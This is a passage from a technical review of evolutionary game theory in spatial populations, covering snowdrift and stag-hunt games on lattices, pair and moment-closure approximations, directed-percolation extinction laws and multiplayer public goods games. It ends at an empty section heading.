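In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice often reduces the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game. They rescaled the payoffs to depend on one number, v = c/(2b − c), the cost relative to the net benefit of mutual cooperation. This gives R = 1, S = 1 − v, T = 1 + v and P = 0, and the mean-field share of cooperators is 1 − v. In the earlier example with b = 5 and c = 1, v is 0.11.

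*Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) studied the same game with eight neighbours per site. Under its update rule, called proportional imitation here, a random player compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour earns more, the player copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. When v was below about 0.1, cooperators almost took over. At higher values, the lattice had fewer cooperators than the mean-field equation predicts, often by more than ten percentage points. Above v = 0.78 they died out, although the equation predicts a share of 22% at that point.

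A single cooperator among defectors earns 8(1 − v), and each neighbouring defector earns 1 + v from it. The cooperator earns at least as much as its neighbours if v is no more than 7/9 (about 0.78), which is the extinction point. In the original terms, b must be at least 8/7 of c.

Isolated cooperators cannot survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Fu and colleagues found that cooperators lasted only when the benefit was at least 6.7 times the cost (c/b below about 0.15), and near this limit they needed clusters of about 60 individuals. The clusters were compact, which reduces contact with defectors, and cooperators had at least three times as many links to one another as to defectors. In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so cooperators do well next to defectors. As v rose, they formed thin, branching filaments and eventually scattered singles and pairs.

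Fu and colleagues measured the shape of a cluster by

γ = (2I − O)/(2I + O),

where I is the number of links within the cluster and O the number of links to defectors outside. In the snowdrift game γ became negative at v ≈ 0.32, and they took this as a sign that cooperators avoid one another. But γ compares a cooperator's neighbours with an even split, not with the make-up of the population. If 40% of players cooperated and stood at random, γ would already be about −0.2. The images of filaments are better evidence for the claim than the sign of γ.

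Roca and colleagues explain the loss differently. In their account, cooperators start to cluster, but this raises the payoffs of adjacent defectors more than their own, and the cluster breaks up. The population stops changing when the share of cooperators in a typical neighbourhood reaches the mean-field value. If cooperators are still somewhat clumped at that point, their share of the whole population must be below that value. The two accounts agree that compact clusters fail to grow, but differ on whether the remaining cooperators have more or fewer cooperating neighbours than they would by chance.

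The effect also depends on how players update. In 1996 Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had found that space *promotes* cooperation in an equivalent game. Roca and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the update rule, since the earlier study used unconditional imitation and the later one proportional imitation. EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, describes the harm to cooperation in snowdrift games as robust to the order of updating, but includes an exception in which individuals inherit a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. When these individuals updated simultaneously, the average probability fell to roughly 10%, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population, but when they updated one at a time, space promoted cooperation.

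### Bistable games with a single winner

Simulations cover finite lattices for finite times. Nicolas Lanchier and his co-authors have proved what happens in the long run on infinite lattices, without assuming weak selection. Unless stated otherwise, their results start from a random arrangement in which each site has the same nonzero probability, however small, of holding strategy A.

Here, a strategy's home advantage is the extra payoff it earns over the other strategy against a player of its own type. In a stag hunt where a hare is worth a, the home advantage is 1 − a for stag hunters and a for hare hunters. The mean-field equation is bistable if both home advantages are positive, and the strategies coexist if both are negative. If only one strategy has a positive home advantage, it takes over.

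In *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Evilsizor and Lanchier, 2013), players update at random times and switch whenever the other strategy would earn more against their current neighbours (four on a square lattice). If both home advantages are positive, the strategy with the larger one takes over from any positive starting density, in any number of dimensions. With a = 0.4, stag hunting takes over a well-mixed population only if more than 40% of players start as stag hunters, but on an infinite lattice 1% is enough. If at least one home advantage is negative, the lattice model and the mean-field equation give the same prediction about whether one strategy wins or both persist.

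The proof starts with 2 × 2 blocks of stag hunters. Each member of a block has at least two stag-hunting neighbours out of four, and an even split favours stag hunting because it has the larger home advantage, so the block never shrinks. A hare hunter with two stag-hunting neighbours switches for the same reason, so nearby blocks can merge and fill the space between them. An infinite lattice has enough blocks close together somewhere to start an expansion that never stops.

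A finite lattice may not contain such a place. Evilsizor and Lanchier show a simulation on 300 × 300 sites that froze with separate rectangles of the favoured strategy. A hare hunter beside a rectangle's straight edge has only one stag-hunting neighbour, so it switches only if a is below 1/4. So when a is between 1/4 and 1/2, the starting density can still decide the outcome in a real population, despite the theorem.

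In *Evolutionary Games on the Lattice* (Lanchier, 2015), payoffs act as birth and death rates. A player with a positive average payoff imposes its strategy on random neighbours at a rate equal to that payoff, and a player with a negative average payoff adopts a random neighbour's strategy at a rate equal to its loss. The model's mean-field approximation is exactly the replicator equation, so any difference between the lattice model's predictions and the equation's comes from local interaction and chance.

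| Assumptions | Result on the infinite lattice |
|---|---|
| A earns more from B than B earns from A, and any A-player with a B neighbour earns more than any B-player with an A neighbour | A takes over |
| A earns enough from A, above a bound set by the other three payoffs | A takes over |
| A loses when it meets B, and loses enough when it meets A | B takes over |
| Players stand on a line with two neighbours each, and the payoffs avoid certain exact ties and zeros | Neighbours become alike, so the strategies do not coexist |
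| Both strategies lose heavily against themselves, and the two losses are similar in size | The strategies coexist |

How similar the two losses must be depends on the neighbourhood. With eight neighbours on a square lattice, the proof of coexistence requires them to be within a factor of 1.4, and this factor approaches 2 as the interaction range grows. With two neighbours on a line, the factor is 1 and the theorem covers no games. The replicator equation allows coexistence at any ratio of the losses.

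Coexistence can disappear on a lattice. Suppose that A earns 0.9 from A and 2 from B, while B earns 1 from A and 0.5 from B. In a well-mixed population, B persists at about 6%. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, an A-player with a B neighbour earns an average of at least 1.04 per neighbour and a B-player earns at most 1, so B dies out.

Lanchier applies the third theorem to the hawk–dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it, and concludes that doves take over if fights do enough harm. But the theorem assumes that a hawk gets a negative payoff even when it meets a dove, which is the best outcome in the game. The theorem therefore covers only games in which every payoff is negative.

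Lanchier's simulations suggest that strategies coexist for a much smaller range of payoffs than in the replicator equation, and that where the equation is bistable, the strategy with the larger home advantage always wins. They also suggest that the lattice model fully agrees with the equation when only one home advantage is positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma. For players on a line, Lanchier proved that defectors win every prisoner's dilemma. For a donation game with eight neighbours, the first theorem proves that defectors win only if b is less than 4/3 of c.

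A different update rule reverses that outcome. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Foxall and Lanchier, 2016) studies players who update at random times by copying their highest-scoring neighbour, regardless of their own payoff. For a donation game on a line, its theorems imply that defectors take over if b is below 2c, and that the population freezes with both strategies present if b is above 2c. For example, two adjacent defectors between long rows of cooperators never change, because each sees the other earning more than the cooperator on its other side.

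The outcome of the stag hunt also depends on the update rule. With eight neighbours, if players copy the highest scorer, stag hunters take over from any positive density when the value of a hare, a, is below 7/8, and they never disappear as long as a is below 1. If payoffs act as birth rates instead, hare hunters take over whenever a is above 7/8. At a = 0.9, stag hunters therefore survive under the first rule but die out under the second.

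### Clustering or just a few fixed neighbours?

On many lattices, a player's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Roca and colleagues compared lattices with random regular graphs that had the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of links between neighbours from the effect of having few fixed neighbours. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, which covers harmony games, prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. They ran each of the 1,681 combinations 100 times on 10,000 sites.

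The lattice and the random graph gave similar results when each player had four neighbours, but the lattice had a much stronger effect on cooperation when each had six or eight. This difference matches the number of triangles in the network, which form when two neighbours of a player are also linked to each other. On a square lattice with four neighbours, none of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, whereas 40% of pairs of neighbours are linked on a triangular lattice with six and 43% on a square lattice with eight. Triangles help a cluster of cooperators grow because a player who copies a cooperator is often also next to that cooperator's cooperating neighbours. Redirecting a few links at random greatly shortened the paths between distant players but left most triangles in place, and the final levels of cooperation barely changed.

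The update rule mattered even more. With proportional imitation, lattices with many triangles greatly increased cooperation in stag hunts, reduced it somewhat in snowdrift games and barely changed it in prisoner's dilemmas. The effects were much weaker when players copied themselves or a neighbour with a probability proportional to payoff. Only unconditional imitation greatly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it also raised cooperation in snowdrift games. Roca and colleagues conclude that space reliably helps cooperation only in the stag hunt, and that its benefit in the prisoner's dilemma is not robust.

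This is consistent with the compact clusters that Fu and colleagues observed under proportional imitation, although the two results seem to conflict until their payoffs are put on the same scale. A cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.15 corresponds to T = 1.18 and S = −0.18, so those cooperators survive only in a small corner of the range of prisoner's dilemmas, which extends to T = 2 and S = −1. Whether that effect is negligible depends on which payoffs occur in nature, which an average over all possible games does not measure.

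An earlier survey by Hauert found that the effects of space were nearly independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the survey's short simulations. Its simulations ran for 48 steps on 51 × 51 sites, but they found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle under probabilistic rules.

Under an imitation rule with adjustable noise, weaker selection reduced the lattice's influence and made its effects on stag hunts and snowdrift games symmetrical. Strong selection helps stag hunters more than it harms cooperators in the snowdrift game, an imbalance that weak-selection formulas do not capture.

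The starting mixture still affected the outcome of stag hunts under proportional imitation, unlike in the theorems for infinite lattices. The outcome switched from full defection to full cooperation at different payoffs depending on whether one third, one half or two thirds of the population started as cooperators. Under unconditional imitation, the switch happened at the same payoffs for all three mixtures, because a random start with any of them almost always contains a small cluster that can grow.

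### Cooperation in rare shapes

Segovia-Martin found that when the temptation T was above 5/3, every cluster of cooperators that survived on the lattice was a filled rectangle at least three sites on each side. At T ≈ 1.67, an average of about two cooperators remained among 10,000 players, the same average as if about one run in four ended with a single nine-player block. Random starts rarely produce such a block, and stray cooperators nearby can destroy it by raising the payoffs of the defectors around it.

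Random regular graphs with eight neighbours per player have almost no triangles to support blocks, and cooperation began to fall at a much lower temptation, from 92% at T = 1.10 to 19% at T = 1.45. At high temptation, the surviving clusters were mostly stars, in which one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, or two such stars joined at their centres. The central player earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it. In both networks, the typical surviving cluster is centred on a cooperator with no defecting neighbours.

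Segovia-Martin describes the collapse near T = 5/3 on the lattice as kinetic, meaning that cooperators run out of growing clusters before the blocks lose the ability to grow. The simulations partly support this. Between T = 1.60 and 1.66, about 60 to 65 clusters per run were still changing when the simulations ended after 100 steps. The cooperation levels in that range therefore only describe the state at step 100, and longer runs could end with more or fewer cooperators.

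| Game | Mean-field prediction | Lattice result | Dependence on the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Cooperators take over | Almost always the same | Slight |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defectors take over | Cooperators can survive in compact clusters | Strong: a wide range of payoffs under unconditional imitation, a small corner under proportional imitation, and apparently none when payoffs act as birth and death rates |
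| Snowdrift | Both strategies coexist at x* | Under proportional imitation, more cooperators than x* if the cost is low, fewer if it is higher, and none if it is very high | Strong: unconditional imitation can raise cooperation instead |
| Stag hunt | The starting mixture decides | Stag hunters often win from lower starting shares, and on an infinite lattice one strategy can win from any positive density | Moderate in simulations, where stag hunters gain under every rule but by different amounts; strong in the theorems when a hare is worth nearly as much as a share of a stag |

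## Does tracking pairs of neighbours repair the approximation?

Mean-field equations fail on a lattice because they leave out clustering. The pair approximation accounts for clustering by tracking the frequencies of neighbouring pairs as well as those of single strategies. It predicts some thresholds that mean-field equations miss, and it can be very accurate on a ring. It fails when the population separates into large patches or when a strategy is close to extinction.

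### A chain of equations

Take a ring on which each player has two neighbours, and suppose that players change strategy only by adopting a neighbour's. Let G_n be the rate at which a defector with n cooperating neighbours becomes a cooperator, and L_n the rate at which a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours becomes a defector. Write p(C) for the share of cooperators, p(CC) for the chance that two adjacent players both cooperate, and p(CDC) for the chance that three players in a row are a cooperator, a defector and a cooperator. Then

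dp(C)/dt = 2G₁p(CDD) + G₂p(CDC) − 2L₁p(CCD) − L₀p(DCD).

The factors of 2 count mirror images, such as CDD and DDC. Pairs of cooperators have a similar equation,

dp(CC)/dt = 2G₁p(CDD) + 2G₂p(CDC) − 2L₁p(CCD),

in which the middle term has doubled because a defector between two cooperators creates two cooperating pairs when it switches. Both equations contain triples. The equations for triples contain groups of four, and the chain continues until it reaches the whole population.

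A moment closure cuts this chain by estimating the larger groups from the smaller ones. The mean-field approximation cuts it at the first link, with p(CDC) = x²(1 − x). The pair approximation keeps pairs and estimates triples by

p(abc) ≈ p(ab)p(bc)/p(b).

The exact frequency of a triple is p(ab) times the chance that the third player is c, given both a and b. The approximation replaces that chance with p(bc)/p(b), the chance of c given b alone. It therefore assumes, as the rule b/c > k does, that a player's neighbours are independent of each other once the player's own strategy is known.

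Because p(CD) = p(C) − p(CC) and p(DD) = 1 − 2p(C) + p(CC), only p(C) and p(CC) remain unknown, and the two equations now form a closed system. Under the same assumption with k neighbours instead of two, each neighbour of a cooperator cooperates independently with probability q(C|C), so the number of cooperating neighbours follows a binomial distribution.

Suppose that 10% of players cooperate and that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.4. The closure gives three cooperators in a row a frequency of 0.04 × 0.04/0.1 = 0.016, sixteen times the mean-field value of 0.001. Sites further apart are correlated only through the sites between them, so the correlation falls from 1/3 between neighbours to 1/9 at two steps and 1/27 at three.

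### A threshold that pairs predict

Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players always defect. The others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability w. The payoffs per round are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Players with higher total scores are less likely to die, and when a player dies, a copy of a random neighbour replaces it.

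In simulations on a ring of 500 sites, defectors took over when w was below 0.6 and tit-for-tat took over when it was above 0.6, whether tit-for-tat started with 10% of the sites or 90%. The pair approximation gives exactly this threshold. The mean-field equation gives a threshold of 7/9, or about 0.78, and wrongly predicts that the starting mixture matters above it.

The mean-field equation's error is visible in the players' scores. Let m = 1/(1 − w) be the average number of rounds per partner. On the ring, the two strategies soon form long runs and compete only where the runs meet. Each player at such a boundary has one neighbour of each type. The tit-for-tat player earns 3m from its tit-for-tat neighbour and m − 1 from the defector. The defector earns m from its defecting neighbour and 5 + (m − 1) from the tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat therefore scores higher if 2m > 5, or w > 0.6.

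In the mean-field equation, rare defectors never form runs, so each has two tit-for-tat neighbours to exploit. A defector earns 2(5 + m − 1), while a tit-for-tat player beside it still earns 4m − 1. Tit-for-tat therefore needs an average of 4.5 rounds instead of 2.5 to resist defectors, which gives the threshold of 7/9.

The mean-field equation also predicts that rare tit-for-tat players always decline, but on the ring a single one can found a lasting population. Nakamaru and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of this event, and it matched their simulations. At w = 0.8, the probability is about one in eight.

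Space can hinder cooperation here as well as help it. In a well-mixed population where players reproduce according to their scores, established tit-for-tat players can resist defectors once w exceeds 0.5. When w is between 0.5 and 0.6, they therefore do better in that population than on the ring. Nakamaru and colleagues attribute this to spite. When neighbours inherit the sites of the dead, a player can gain by lowering its neighbour's score.

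### Two recent comparisons

A ring also suits the pair approximation in Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026), *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*. Their players sometimes revise their strategies together. At each step, a random player teams up with a neighbour with probability h, and the two make a joint change if it harms neither and benefits at least one. Otherwise the player chooses alone and defects. Two adjacent defectors who switch together each gain b and pay c to both of their neighbours, so they switch if b > 2c. The share of cooperators x then follows

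dx/dt = 2h p(DD) − (1 − h)x.

With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 0.9, the mean-field assumption p(DD) = (1 − x)² gives 79% cooperators, while the pair approximation gives 73%. As h approaches 1, the two predictions rise to 100% and 80%. Joint switching uses up adjacent defectors and leaves isolated ones, who have no defecting partner to switch with, and the mean-field equation does not account for this. In simulations with 100 players, Das Bairagya and colleagues found that the pair prediction stayed within one standard deviation of the simulated average over the full range of h.

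Pairs do less well at predicting infections on a random regular graph. Leibenzon, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial correlations in SIS processes on random regular graphs*, studied a disease that confers no immunity. An infected individual infects each susceptible neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate 1, after which it can catch the disease again. Infection plays the part of reproduction into an empty site, and recovery plays the part of death. With Λ = βk, the predicted long-run share of infected individuals is

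1 − 1/Λ in the mean-field approximation and 1 − 1/[Λ − 1/(k − 1)] in the pair approximation.

At Λ = 1.7 and k = 4, the mean-field approximation gives an infected share of 41%, and the pair approximation gives 27%. A model by Leibenzon and colleagues, which tracks correlations at every distance across the network, gives about 24% and comes within 1–2% of simulations with 10,000 individuals. Tracking pairs therefore removes most of the mean-field error but still overestimates the infected share.

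A large random regular graph contains almost no short loops, so loops cannot explain the remaining error. The error more likely comes from the history of each site. A susceptible individual between two infected ones may have infected both of them before it recovered. The states of its two neighbours are then correlated even given its own present state, whereas the closure assumes they are independent.

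### What pairs leave out

Short loops cause errors in the closure because they connect a site's neighbours directly. In the earlier example with 10% cooperators, the closure implies that the two ends of a triple both cooperate with probability 0.02, which is 0.016 with a cooperator in the middle plus 0.004 with a defector there. But if the three sites form a triangle, the ends are also neighbours, so the closure contradicts its own pair frequencies, which put this probability at 0.04.

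*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam, 2011) compares a triangular lattice, where the shortest loop has three steps, with a hexagonal lattice, where it has six. A pair approximation can work well on the hexagonal lattice but fail for the same process on the triangular one. If the network also changes in response to its occupants, even tracking triples may bring little improvement.

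Mutation can also make pair equations inaccurate, plausibly because it scatters single mutants among players of the other strategy, while older lineages live in clusters. A cooperator's average neighbourhood is then taken over both isolated and clustered cooperators, and may not describe the surroundings of either.

Large patches are a more serious problem. Suppose cooperators make up 80% of one half of a large lattice and 20% of the other, scattered at random within each half. Over the whole lattice, 50% of players cooperate and the correlation between neighbours is 0.36. Under the closure, these figures imply a correlation of 0.13 along a path of two steps and less than 0.01 along a path of five. But the true correlation between any two sites in the same half is 0.36, however far apart they are.

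Nakamaru and colleagues encountered this limit when they moved their game to a square lattice with eight neighbours per site. The pair approximation predicted that the starting mixture would decide the winner for w between 0.49 and 0.77, and simulations on 100 × 100 sites matched this prediction. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs when it started with 70% or 90% of the sites and lost when it started with 50% or less. On an infinite lattice, though, the starting mixture would not matter, as in the stag hunt, because the winner is whichever strategy advances at the boundaries between regions dominated by different strategies. The pair approximation misses this because it tracks only averages over the whole lattice, which don't show that such regions exist.

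Adding triples or groups of four does not solve this problem if the patches are much larger than four sites. Stacey and colleagues argue that a closure would have to track groups about as large as the patches. They also show that swapping organisms without altering the pair frequencies can change which consumer wins in the host–consumer model.

Differences in the environment have a similar effect. If cooperators thrive on rich soil and struggle on poor soil, a single value of p(CC) averages over both. Separate values for each soil would help, but the model would also need values for pairs with one member on each, and still more values if soil quality varied gradually.

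The number of variables grows quickly with the number of possible states per site, even in a uniform environment. With n states, there are n(n + 1)/2 types of pair, and one fewer independent variable because the pair frequencies must add up to 1. A lattice full of cooperators and defectors has three types of pair, so two equations are enough. A host–consumer model with two competing types of consumer has four states, because a site can also hold a host or be empty, so it has ten types of pair and needs nine independent variables. Even with these extra variables, Stacey found that the pair equations almost always favour the consumer with the higher transmissibility, which is not what happens on the lattice.

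### Close to extinction

If players only copy their neighbours, a strategy that disappears from the population cannot return. The population is then in an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave. The infection model also has an absorbing state, because the disease cannot return once nobody carries it.

Just above the threshold for survival, the remaining infected individuals form clusters with wide gaps between them. The typical size of these patterns, the correlation length, grows without limit as the infection rate approaches the threshold. A closure that follows groups of two, three or ten sites will therefore fail once the rate is close enough. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* reports that mean-field equations and moment closures are least reliable in this region, even for short-term predictions.

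For k = 4, the pair formula for the infected share can be rewritten as (Λ − 4/3)/(Λ − 1/3). Its threshold of 4/3 is an improvement on the mean-field value of 1. But just above the threshold, the infected share still rises in direct proportion to the distance from it, as in the mean-field formula. The pair approximation makes the same prediction for a square lattice, which also has four neighbours per site and no triangles, but on a real square lattice the rise is not proportional.

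That law comes from directed percolation. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) describes a simple version on a grid whose sites are open with probability p and otherwise blocked. A connected path starts at the left edge, and an open site joins it if at least one of the site's three neighbours in the previous column is already on it. If p is small, every path soon ends. Above a critical value of p, a path can continue indefinitely. If each column is a moment in time, the same model describes a population whose members reproduce into nearby sites and die.

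Many different models follow the same power laws near their extinction thresholds, and physicists group such models into a universality class. A critical exponent is the power in one of these laws. In the table below, ε is the distance above the threshold and t is time. The estimates come from *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions*.

| Quantity | Power law | Two dimensions | Mean field |
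|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occupied sites | ε^β | β = 0.583 | β = 1 |
| Correlation length | ε^(−ν) | ν = 0.733 | ν = 0.5 |
| Chance that one founder's descendants survive until t, at the threshold | t^(−δ) | δ = 0.4505 | δ = 1 |
| Average number of descendants at t, at the threshold | t^θ | θ = 0.230 | θ = 0 |

The differences are large. In two dimensions, a tenfold drop in ε makes the correlation length 5.4 times as long, so a typical pattern covers about 29 times as many sites. At the threshold, the chance that a founder's descendants survive falls 100-fold between t = 10 and t = 1,000 in mean-field theory, but only about eightfold in two dimensions. *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* explains that the mean-field exponents are exact only in four or more spatial dimensions.

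Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured which models belong to the directed percolation class. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists the conditions: the population must decline continuously to a single absorbing state, one positive quantity must describe the transition, interactions must be short-range, and the model must have no special symmetries or fixed random differences between sites. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but extensive simulations support it. *Universality classes in nonequilibrium lattice systems* reports that the same exponents also appear in some models with several absorbing states. Stacey recounts that mathematicians proposed directed percolation in 1957, and that the first experiment to match its exponents closely, on a liquid crystal, came in 2007.

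In the host–consumer model, the extinction of consumers usually follows the laws of directed percolation. Stacey and colleagues simulated consumers that live for a single time step on a square lattice. In the mean-field approximation, a consumer surrounded by four hosts replaces itself if 4τ > 1, so its transmissibility τ must exceed 0.25. On the lattice, the threshold was about 0.29 when hosts refilled empty sites as fast as possible, and 0.5 when they never did. Extinction followed directed percolation once hosts spread into a neighbouring empty site with a probability of about 0.02 or more per step. Without any regrowth, it followed different laws, those of dynamic percolation, because consumers could use each site only once.

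### The last cooperators

Lattice games can also follow directed percolation. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) simulated players who update in random order and adopt a neighbour's strategy with a probability that depends on the payoff difference. As the temptation to defect increased, the population passed continuously from all cooperators, through a mixture, to all defectors. The all-cooperator and all-defector states are both absorbing. Szabó and Tőke found the exponents of directed percolation both where defectors vanish and where cooperators vanish.

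This result arises because cooperators, when rare, behave like an infection. They spread only by converting neighbours, disappear when they revert to defection, and never arise spontaneously. The payoffs determine how fast these events happen, but not the exponents. Halving the distance to the extinction point therefore reduces the share of cooperators by about a third, whereas with mean-field exponents it would halve the share.

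The extinction of a strategy can still follow directed percolation when a third strategy is added. Szabó, Antal and colleagues found this in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, where they added tit-for-tat players to lattices of one, two and three dimensions and forced all players to cooperate some of the time. However, the exponents do not give the level of temptation at which a strategy dies out, and simulations remain the most dependable way to find it.

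## What changes when more than two individuals play at once?

When more than two individuals play together, a well-mixed population can have a stable mixture of strategies that it reaches only if it starts with enough cooperators. On a lattice, groups overlap, so an individual's payoff also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

### When a group game is a sum of pairs

The standard group game is the public goods game. Each of G players either cooperates by paying c into a common pool or defects by paying nothing. The contributions are multiplied by a factor r, and all G players share the total equally, including the defectors. With n cooperators, each cooperator gets rnc/G − c and each defector gets rnc/G. If r lies between 1 and G, every contribution benefits the group as a whole, but the contributor gets back only rc/G from its own contribution, which is less than the c it paid.

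This public goods game is a sum of donation games, even though the players share a pool. A contribution gives rc/G to each of the other G − 1 players and leaves the contributor with a net cost of c(1 − r/G), which can be divided evenly among the G − 1 pairwise interactions. With G = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator in effect plays four donation games, each with a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) likewise reduces the public goods game to a series of pairwise interactions. The reduction works because each additional cooperator in the group changes a player's payoff by the same amount.

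When a game has a threshold, its payoffs can't be written as a sum of two-player payoffs. For example, if three of five players must contribute before anyone benefits, the first two contributions produce no benefit, and the third produces all of it.

Synergy also rules it out. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, study groups in which the first cooperator adds b to the total benefit, the second adds bδ, the third bδ², and so on. A player with j cooperating co-players therefore adds bδʲ by cooperating and receives a share of bδʲ/G. Averaging over random groups gives

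f_C − f_D = (b/G)(1 − x + δx)^(G−1) − c,

where x is the share of cooperators. If δ is above 1, this difference rises steadily with x, and the game behaves like a stag hunt. With G = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 1.5, cooperators take over if they start above 45%. If δ is below 1, the difference falls steadily, as in the snowdrift game. With b = 6 and δ = 0.5, cooperators settle at 59%. In both cases the difference crosses zero at most once, so a group game can be irreducible to pairs and still produce only the outcomes of two-player games.

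### A second balance point

A new outcome requires the advantage of cooperating to rise and then fall. In a three-player game, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the gain from cooperating instead of defecting when none, one or both of the other players cooperate. In a well-mixed population,

f_C − f_D = (1 − x)²d₀ + 2x(1 − x)d₁ + x²d₂.

This is a quadratic in x, whereas the two-player difference is linear. If d₁ lies exactly halfway between d₀ and d₂, the squared terms cancel and the difference is linear again. Otherwise the curve can cross zero twice.

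Suppose that each player receives 3 if at least two of the three contribute, and that contributing costs 1. A contribution then pays only if exactly one other player contributes, so d₀ = −1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = −1, and

f_C − f_D = 6x(1 − x) − 1.

The balance points are at 21% and 79% cooperators. Cooperators die out if they start below 21%, and settle at 79% if they start above it. A two-player game can have a critical mass or a stable mixture, but not both. If the benefit drops from 3 to just below 2, the two balance points meet at 50% and vanish, so cooperation falls from half the population to zero.

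Larger groups allow more equilibria in which both strategies coexist. According to *Evolving synergetic interactions*, a game with m players and two strategies has at most m − 1 such equilibria.

In *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, De Jaegher (2020) found that when cooperating is costly enough, well-mixed populations cooperate more at low and high thresholds than at intermediate ones. A contribution matters only if the group would otherwise be one contributor short of the threshold. In a group of nine with a threshold of five, the chance of this is at most 27%, whatever the share of cooperators, but with a threshold of two or eight it can reach 39%.

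### Overlapping groups

On a network, modellers usually let each individual form a group with its k neighbours and also join the groups those neighbours form. On a square lattice with four neighbours per site, an individual then plays in five groups of five, and its payoff depends on 13 sites. It shares two groups with each adjacent player, two with each diagonal player, and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. With linear returns the payoff is still a sum over pairs, but the game differs from a donation game played along the links because many of these pairs are not neighbours and cannot copy each other directly.

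Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived weak-selection thresholds for this version on any network, using the same random-walk meeting times as Allen and colleagues. They calculated the thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight sites. Every network except the fully connected ones favoured cooperation when r was large enough. In the donation game with death–birth updating, more than half of the networks never favoured cooperation.

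Part of this contrast arises because contributors in a public goods game get back some of their own contribution. On a large star, where no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in the donation game, Wang and Su found a threshold of r = 4. Each outer site belongs to its own group of two and to the hub's large group. With c = 1, contributing to both costs it 2 and returns r/2 from the small group and almost nothing from the large one. At r = 4 the return roughly equals the cost, so the outer sites no longer face a dilemma. A square lattice with eight neighbours per site is better evidence that structure supports altruism, because its threshold under death–birth updating is about 5.79, well below the value of 9 at which a contribution returns its full cost to the contributor.

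Triangles also matter in multiplayer games. Wang and Su found that they noticeably lower the threshold under death–birth updating, because players both interact and compete with their neighbours' neighbours. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that the pair approximation misses this effect because it ignores second neighbours. For two-player games on a regular graph, one number, the σ introduced earlier, summarises the effect of structure. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) reports that when payoffs do not split into pairs, a game for k + 1 players needs up to k such numbers.

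### Following each player's number of cooperating neighbours

*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) tests a more detailed method than the pair approximation on random regular graphs. In its main model, each player receives a payoff only from the group centred on itself. With k = 4 and c = 1, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns r(m + 1)/5 − 1 and a defector earns rm/5. Players imitate random neighbours by the same noisy rule that Hauert and Szabó use.

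The mean-field approximation predicts that cooperators die out at every r. When a cooperator and a neighbouring defector compare payoffs, each belongs to the other's group. If the other three members of each group are chosen at random, both groups contain the same number of cooperators on average, and the defector's payoff is higher by the cost of contributing.

The approximate master equations sort players into ten classes by their own strategy and how many of their four neighbours cooperate. A player changes class when it or one of its neighbours switches strategy. The equations use the class's own rate for the player's switches and, for a neighbour's switches, an average rate over all neighbouring pairs with the same two strategies. The pair approximation assumes that the number of cooperating neighbours follows a binomial distribution, while these equations calculate the distribution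 as it changes.

The method still ignores loops. It assumes that two adjacent players' counts of cooperating neighbours are independent once their strategies are known, but a shared neighbour contributes to both. The equations therefore describe an infinite tree, which a large random regular graph closely resembles.

Without noise, the equations and simulations with 100,000 players both give a survival threshold of r = 2.5. A cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than an adjacent defector earns 2r/5 − 1 more than the defector, which is positive only when r > 2.5. As noise increases, the threshold approaches r = 5, where a contributor gets back the full value of its contribution. Under this imitation rule, the network therefore helps cooperators only if payoffs influence copying strongly enough.

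The equations and simulations differ when r is above 5 and there is no noise. In the simulations, the last defectors form clusters of one or two that wander across the network and merge when they meet, until only one cluster is left. On an infinite tree, the clusters may never meet, so the equations predict a lasting share of defectors.

This version of the game also reduces to pairwise interactions, because returns are linear and each player's payoff comes from one group. It is a donation game along the links with b/c = 4r/(5 − r), and the noise-free threshold corresponds to b/c = 4. The mean-field prediction therefore fails because it assumes random mixing, not because of the number of players. Takiguchi and Nemoto also analysed overlapping groups, where the strong-noise threshold is again 5.

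### Four models of the same microbial game

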